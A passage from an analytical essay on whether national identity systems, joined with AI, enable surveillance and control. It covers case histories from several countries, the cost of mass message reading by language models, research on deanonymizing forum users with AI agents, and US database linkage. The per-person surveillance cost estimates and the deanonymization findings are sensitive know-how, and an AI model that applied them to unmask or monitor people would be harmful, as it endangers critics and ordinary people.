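The next year, Parliament expanded the use of the tax file number, which the tax office had until then used mainly for its own records. Australians may decline to give the number to an employer or a bank, but the tax office then takes tax from their wages or interest at the highest rate, which makes refusal impractical for most people. By the early 1990s, the government also required the number from people claiming many benefits, although it had presented the scheme as a tax measure.

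Australia's identity requirement soon returned for the same reason, but in a weaker form. The tax file number has no card or photograph, the police can't demand it in the street, and a privacy law passed in the same year restricts who may use it. Nearly four decades later, it is still used mainly for tax, benefits, pensions and student loans. Critics of the Australia Card confined identification by number to fewer parts of life, but did not end it.

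In 2006, a later government planned a health and welfare "Access Card", again partly to prevent fraud, but the plan ended when that government lost the 2007 election. A voluntary digital ID system got its own law in 2024. By then, data breaches at a phone company and a health insurer had exposed copies of millions of people's identity details, and ministers could cite the breaches as a reason to stop companies from keeping such copies.

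### Two Swiss votes

Swiss voters rejected an electronic ID in March 2021 by 64 percent to 36. The government wanted to make online dealings with public offices and businesses easier, and neither AI nor fraud was its main reason. Private companies would have issued the ID under state supervision, and opponents campaigned mostly against that arrangement. Three days after the vote, all parliamentary groups filed identical motions for a state-issued ID.

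The new version is free and voluntary. The federal government issues it, and people keep it on their own phones. In September 2025, 50.4 percent of voters approved it, a margin of about 21,000 votes. The government's reasons for proposing it had hardly changed, so the design probably explains much of the shift, though four more years of doing things online may also have helped.

Voters said no in 2021, legislators dealt with the main objection, and voters then said yes. It would be misleading to call this a ratchet or to call the 2021 vote a permanent reversal.

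### What made reversal possible

| Scheme | Original reason | What ended it | What came afterwards, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| British wartime cards, 1939–1952 | War and rationing | Police overuse, cost and a change of government | A new card in 2006, for reasons that included terrorism and identity fraud |
| British card and register, 2006–2010 | Terrorism, illegal work, identity and benefit fraud | An election | A digital ID plan in 2025, to reduce illegal migration |
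| British digital ID plan, 2025–2026 | Illegal migration | Public opposition and a new prime minister | Digital right-to-work checks continue without it |
| South Korean real-name law, 2007–2012 | Abusive comments | A court, after a huge data theft | No return for websites; face checks for phone lines in 2026, to stop phone fraud |
| First Mexican phone register, 2009–2012 | Kidnapping and extortion | False entries and failure to reduce crime | A biometric register in 2021, for the same reason |
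| Second Mexican phone register, 2021–2022 | Phone crime | A court | A register without central biometrics in 2026, for the same reason |
| Australia Card, 1985–1987 | Tax and benefit fraud | The Senate and public opposition | A wider tax number in 1988, for the same reason |
| First Swiss electronic ID, 2019–2021 | Convenience | A referendum | A state-issued version in 2025, for the same reason |

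AI impersonation is not the main official reason for any of these schemes or their successors, though older kinds of fraud appear often in the table. Governments were returning to identification long before voice cloning.

A small user base makes repeal easier, as in Britain in 2010, but it isn't essential. South Korea's law affected tens of millions of people, but almost nothing else depended on it, as with the British card. Korean websites could stop checking names and their comment pages would still work. If India switched off Aadhaar, ration shops would immediately need another way to check their customers.

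Britain abandoned its wartime identity cards even though 39 agencies used the register behind them. By then, rationing was winding down and the health service had taken what it needed from the register. If officials had tried to end the cards in 1943, they would have had to redesign the rationing system first.

Someone outside the government's control also had to be able to block the requirement: a court in South Korea, the Senate in Australia, and voters in Switzerland. Evidence that a system has failed is a less reliable safeguard. Mexico's first register failed very publicly, and the government responded nine years later by proposing a stricter one.

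In several of these countries, opponents had to defeat identity schemes repeatedly, because supporters need only one to survive. If each new attempt had a 30 percent chance of producing a lasting system, whatever happened to earlier ones, the chance that at least one of four attempts would last is about 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). This differs from Higgs's ratchet because new schemes need not build on old ones. The 2006 British scheme, for example, took only the idea from the wartime cards. A country could still reach the same outcome by trying often enough. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity*, a September 2026 review by Britain's public spending watchdog, suggests one reason the odds may be lower in countries like Britain: without a history of mandatory ID, a system succeeds only if people find it useful.

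### Why these cases can't give a rate

The table doesn't show that identity schemes usually fail or that they usually return in some form, because it lists schemes that are famous for having failed. It would look the same whether its eight reversals came from ten schemes or five hundred. It also omits schemes that lasted without opposition and minor requirements that officials quietly dropped.

The evidence that abandoned schemes return has a similar problem. Writers bring up the Australia Card whenever a government proposes something like it, so schemes that ended without a successor are less likely to be remembered. "Return" is also loosely defined. If South Korea's face checks count as the return of its real-name law, premise 4 becomes almost impossible to refute, because every country eventually adopts some new identity check.

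Phone registration would be a good case for properly measuring how often countries abandon identity requirements, because well over a hundred governments have introduced it and the starting dates are mostly public. Researchers could list every such law, including the obscure ones, and check after ten and twenty years whether it was still in force, whether it had become stricter and what had happened to the records.

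## Whether identity systems enable AI surveillance and control

The fifth premise is that identity systems make AI surveillance and control easier, and that those who run the systems will use them for that purpose. Surveillance and control involve three separate powers. Watching means linking records of actions to the people who took them. Judging means drawing conclusions from those records, such as who is likely to join a protest. Excluding means denying someone a service, a payment or a journey, often by cancelling a credential.

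| Power | Example | What AI adds | What an official identity adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Police find out who wrote an anonymous post | It can recognise faces and match accounts | A quick and nearly certain link to a name |
| Judging | An agency searches private messages for signs of dissent | It makes reading very cheap | A way to read everything from one person together |
| Excluding | A bank freezes a protester's account | It can choose targets faster | A way to recognise the person wherever they apply |

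### How a shared number joins databases

Suppose an official wants to combine a clinic's records with a phone company's. Both list a Maria Garcia born on May 4, 1980, but at different addresses. These may be two women, or one who has moved. If 40,000 people in the country have that name and their birth dates fall evenly over 80 years, about three in four of them share a birth date with another Maria Garcia. An official who merged the files by name and birth date would often attribute one woman's illness to another.

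If both organisations have recorded the same national number for Garcia, a computer can match her files in seconds with few mistakes. The number doesn't have to reveal anything about her, as long as it is unique to her and doesn't change.

The two organisations can match their records without using the same number. If the clinic records a health number and the phone company a passport number, any third file that lists both will connect them. India created this kind of link when it required people to connect Aadhaar to their tax numbers. Credentials that give each site a different pseudonym prevent this kind of matching.

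### The cost of reading a million people's messages

Joined records are of little use to a government that can't read them all. Suppose it wants to read 10,000 words of messages, posts and transcribed calls a day from each of a million people, or 10 billion words in total. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so this would take about 83,000 full-time readers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, most of whom did other work, for a country of 16 million people.

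Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Three English words usually make about four tokens, so 10 billion words is roughly 13.3 billion tokens.

| Reader | Assumed price | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83,000 people | $20,000 a year each | $4.6 million | $1.7 billion |
| A larger AI model | $3 per million tokens | $40,000 | $14.6 million |
| A small AI model | $0.10 per million tokens | $1,330 | $490,000 |

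Companies already sold models at both prices in 2025. The model's answers would cost extra, but a 100-token verdict on each person would add only 100 million tokens a day. The small model would therefore cost about 50 cents per person per year.

This estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the words. A government that can't get past the encryption on a messaging app can't give its messages to the model, however cheap reading becomes. The estimate also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would receive the names of a thousand innocent people daily. A police force that must justify its actions in court would need staff to check those names, though a government that mainly wants to frighten people might not check them.

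AI can read text just as easily without a name attached. An identity system makes it possible to link a sarcastic post, a train booking and a donation to the same person, and to find that person.

### Finding people without an identity register

AI can sometimes identify the person behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the owners of 338 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who the owners were because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. Before the test, the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agents named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

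People who publish a link to their own CV make little effort to hide their identity, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which the publisher had partly redacted. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent apparently identified nine and got two wrong, though nobody could fully verify those matches.

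In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories in two and had a system match the halves. Based on results with 10,000 candidates, they estimate that with a million the system would still find about 35 percent of the true matches, and that nine in ten of the matches it proposed would be correct. They call this a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. The experiments date from February 2026 or earlier, so today's models would probably do better.

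A real-name register is still a more powerful tool than AI for a government that wants to unmask its critics. It can identify people who write too little for a model to recognise, and it doesn't have the model's error rate of one name in ten. But abolishing the register would not stop AI from unmasking people, so the anonymity that opponents of identity systems are defending is already weaker than it was.

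Face recognition can identify people who have said nothing. American immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan a person's face and search several government databases for a match. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed say in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (2026) that the app was integral to an enforcement campaign in Minnesota that led to 4,000 arrests, by the city of Minneapolis's estimate. They don't say how many of those arrests depended on the app.

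The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also plans to extend the technology beyond federal agents to local police, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies could eventually get an app that checks immigration status.

Face recognition depends partly on identity systems. Software can name a face only by comparing it with a named photograph, and governments have many such photographs because people had to supply them for passports, visas and licences. Social media is the main alternative source. Clearview AI, an American company, built its face-search service from billions of pictures copied from websites.

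Data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, offer a third way to find people. Many sell location records from phone apps. These may contain a device number instead of a name, but a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office is easy to link to its owner. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of phone records. A report for the US director of national intelligence, declassified in 2023, acknowledged that American intelligence agencies buy such data.

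### Joining American databases without an identity card

The United States has no national identity card, but its government has been linking its databases. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) calls for removing barriers between agencies' data to reduce duplication and detect overpayments and fraud. This concern about fraud predates deepfakes and does not depend on them.

One result is the expansion of SAVE, a 40-year-old system with which officials checked whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that in 2025 DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls.

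DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) describes the new search. An official enters a person's name, birth date and at least one identifying number, which can be just the last four digits of a Social Security number. The Social Security Administration replies whether each item matches and returns codes showing the person's citizenship status and whether they have died. DHS also planned to accept driving licence numbers, partly to "gain access to other government enumerators", meaning other identifying numbers. A state's licence records would then link a person's licence number to another of their identifying numbers.

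American Oversight, a watchdog group, lists other sources that DHS has named, including student aid records and the Medicare and Medicaid lists. *USCIS Enhances Voter Verification Systems*, a statement from the agency that runs SAVE, reports more than 205 million SAVE queries by October 2025, compared with 25 million in all of 2024.

By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. Many of those flags were wrong. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) reports that the system flagged 2,724 of 18 million voters in Texas, and that counties later confirmed at least 578 of those flagged, about a fifth, were citizens. Knutson writes for a partisan outlet, but takes the figure from the Texas government. Although the system flags few voters, the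 citizens it flags by mistake may have to prove their citizenship to keep their vote.

In June 2026, a federal judge blocked the expanded system for violating privacy law. On September 25, the Supreme Court let the government use it again for now, with three justices dissenting. NPR also reports that the administration is using SAVE and other records to compile lists of the adult citizens in each state, a project that faces a separate legal challenge.

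The limits on SAVE depend heavily on officials' restraint. DHS says in a notice that nobody may use SAVE information for non-criminal immigration enforcement, but in the same notice it lets other parts of the department receive the information for immigration and law enforcement work. Using SAVE is officially optional for states, but Knutson reports that DHS has tried to make disaster and anti-terrorism funding conditional on its use.

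A government can therefore join its databases without issuing an identity card. But DHS relied on Social Security numbers, which almost every American has and which already serve much of the purpose of a national identity number. The American case therefore gives little reason to think that a government could join its databases without a shared number. SAVE does not need AI to compare names and numbers. AI would matter more if officials used it to judge people from the combined records.

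### Shutting people out

Police can watch someone without knowing their name, but it is hard to exclude a person without a reliable way to recognise them when they return. A face is sometimes enough. In 2022, the company that owns Madison Square Garden in New York used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, but this worked only at the company's own venues. An official identity can be used to exclude someone at every bank, border and office that asks for one, so exclusion can do more harm as more activities require identification.

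Democracies also use this power. In February 2022, the Canadian government invoked emergency powers against truck drivers and others blocking central Ottawa. Police gave banks the names of people involved, and the banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. The banks could act quickly because they already knew the name behind every account. Most people regained access within days, and a federal court ruled in 2024 that the government had been wrong to invoke the powers.

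In the United States, three people who had observed immigration enforcement allege in a lawsuit that DHS illegally recorded them and revoked their membership of its trusted-traveller programmes, which offer faster border checks (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). Court records from Maine show how immigration agents' data on individuals can reach the officers who screen travellers (Kimery, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, 2026). If the allegations are true, the government watched people at a protest and then used their official identities to punish them elsewhere.

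People who depend on a single provider are the most exposed to surveillance and control. Woodruff and colleagues discuss refugee camps where people scan their irises to receive food and cash. The scans make it harder to claim twice, but they create a permanent database of people who may be in danger. A simple code might work well enough instead. A refugee whose scan fails, or whose record someone deletes, can't go to another provider.

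Privacy technology protects people less from exclusion than from surveillance, because an issuer can revoke a credential even when it can't trace its use. People are better protected from exclusion when they can get the same service another way and appeal quickly. The EU wallet law's guarantee that using the wallet is voluntary therefore offers a protection against exclusion that cryptography can't.

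### Estonia

Estonia's experience suggests that even an extensive identity system is not enough to produce control. The country has issued compulsory identity cards since 2002, and residents use them to vote online, sign contracts and collect prescriptions. Each person has a permanent number that appears in many public and private databases. Government bodies keep separate databases but can query one another's through a common exchange called X-Road. Estonia could assemble a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, yet it holds free elections, and Freedom House, an American democracy group, regularly ranks its internet among the freest in the world.

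Estonia has remained free partly because of how its digital identity system is designed. X-Road, which agencies use to exchange data, records queries, and for much of their data, residents can check online which officials have viewed it. The other reasons have little to do with technology. Estonia has independent courts and a free press, and EU law restricts what its government may do with personal data. Sweden and Denmark have also remained free after more than half a century of using national identity numbers.

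Diehm and Royer reject Estonia's reputation as a success. They cite a flaw that weakened the cryptography of more than 750,000 identity cards and went undetected for three years, and €21.5 million in losses from cyber and payment fraud in 2023. Both are good reasons to doubt claims that the system is infallible, but they are security failures, and neither involves the government using identity cards to control people.

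The stronger reply is that Estonia's record may not last. For most of the past two decades, no government could afford to read everything its residents wrote, so both the expense and the law protected people from surveillance. If reading everything a person writes costs 50 cents a year, only the law still protects them.

A register can also outlast the government that built it. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, the country had an unusually thorough population register that recorded people's religion. The occupiers used it to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews died in the Holocaust, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians also attribute the difference to other factors, including the kind of occupation government and the difficulty of escape, so it is uncertain how much the register contributed. Diehm and Royer say that occupying forces in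 Ukraine have searched seized databases for civilians to kill. Estonia borders Russia, so it has to consider who might hold its records if it lost a war.

### Police AI and protest in China

The best statistical evidence that AI helps a government control people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020. It also uses about 3 million government purchase contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

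Chinese police buy more of this technology after unrest, so places with more AI may also have more protests. A direct comparison could therefore make AI look useless, or even harmful to order. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but can't be controlled by police. They first worked out which conditions, such as thunder and rain, made unrest more or less likely when protests were happening elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether weather that favored protests led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more AI.

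Protest-friendly weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where police had bought one standard deviation more AI in total, a typical difference between places. When police bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was about half. Cameras on their own made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

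Places that bought more AI may have tightened control in other ways at the same time, because AI purchases, unlike the weather, weren't effectively random. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career ambitions, and none accounted for the result. The estimate for AI alone is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's political stability doesn't rest mainly on AI so far.

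The more serious limitation for the fifth premise is that the study measures the effect of face recognition, not identity systems. Everyone in the places it compares was already subject to the same national identity card system, so it can't show whether the cameras would have worked as well without one. One possible sign of a connection is a contract in which a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a face-recognition system, covering at least 30 million people, to expand its "identity information collection system". If police needed named photographs to use the cameras, the identity system contributed to the effect, but nobody has measured how much.

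### Lasting dictatorship

Evidence from a few years can't settle how identity systems might be used over centuries. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan, the economist who defended Higgs's ratchet, observes that the Soviet and Chinese dictatorships softened mainly because their leaders died and the successors no longer wanted to rule in the same way. The successors could also see that freer countries were richer. But new surveillance technology could expose disloyal officials before they reached the top, and life-extending technology could delay succession. A world government would leave no freer country for comparison. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a global totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

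His argument assumes that technology will help rulers more than their opponents, and that a single government can come to control the world. It also assumes that an extremely long dictatorship would be so bad that even a small chance of one justifies great effort to prevent it. Someone who accepts these assumptions has a reason to oppose tools of control that look harmless under the present government.

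It is less clear how much refusing an identity system would help. India enrolled a billion people in under six years, so a determined dictatorship could build its own register fairly quickly. Having to build one would still give its opponents time, which could be valuable because a new dictatorship is probably easiest to resist in its first few years, when it doesn't yet know who they are.

### Dangerous inventions

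The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the strongest argument on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if people could make nuclear weapons from ordinary materials at home. If even one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world today. Punishing them afterwards wouldn't save the cities they had destroyed, so someone would have to find them before they acted.

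Bostrom therefore considers an extreme system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for signs that someone is building a weapon. He claims that a civilisation might need to be capable of very effective preventive policing if it discovered a sufficiently dangerous technology. He doesn't recommend introducing the system now, and he acknowledges that it could make lasting tyranny more likely.

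The case for using surveillance to prevent mass destruction assumes that cheap methods of mass destruction are possible, that they would arrive before cheap defences, and that controlling materials or equipment wouldn't be enough. It also assumes that the people running the surveillance would be less dangerous than the people they were watching. Advanced AI makes the earlier assumptions easier to believe, since it could help someone design a biological weapon, but it also makes the surveillance easier to abuse.

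Even if Bostrom is right, his argument only weakly supports identity cards. Police could use a register to find out who lives in a house, but not what they are making in the kitchen. To prevent an attack, the authorities would need to watch and judge what people do. Identifying people would help mainly once the AI had found something suspicious.

### Fake citizens

A more immediate worry is that unchecked fake people could damage democracy before any government does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023) that AI systems able to pass for human could destroy the trust a free society depends on, and he wanted severe penalties for those who make them.

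Suppose a city asks residents whether it should subsidise a stadium, and 1,200 people write in against it and 800 in favour. The developer has AI write 1,000 more letters of support from people who don't exist. The city now counts 1,800 in favour and 1,200 against. Councillors who notice the fraud may decide to ignore all public comments, including the 2,000 honest ones.

The worry is justified only if fakes can get past filters in large numbers and either change decisions or drive real people out of the debate. There is better evidence that fakes get through in large numbers than that they have these effects. The FCC received millions of fake comments in 2017, but its commissioners voted along party lines, so the comments probably didn't decide the outcome. Fakes might do more harm where officials haven't made up their minds, or where people learn from one another which opinions are common.

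Dennett's worry and Caplan's don't necessarily require opposite policies, because names may not be the only way to keep out fake people. The city needs to know only that each letter comes from a different resident, and an anonymous credential could show that if people didn't rent theirs out in bulk. If the city asked for names instead, it would also end up with a list of the 1,200 people who opposed the stadium.
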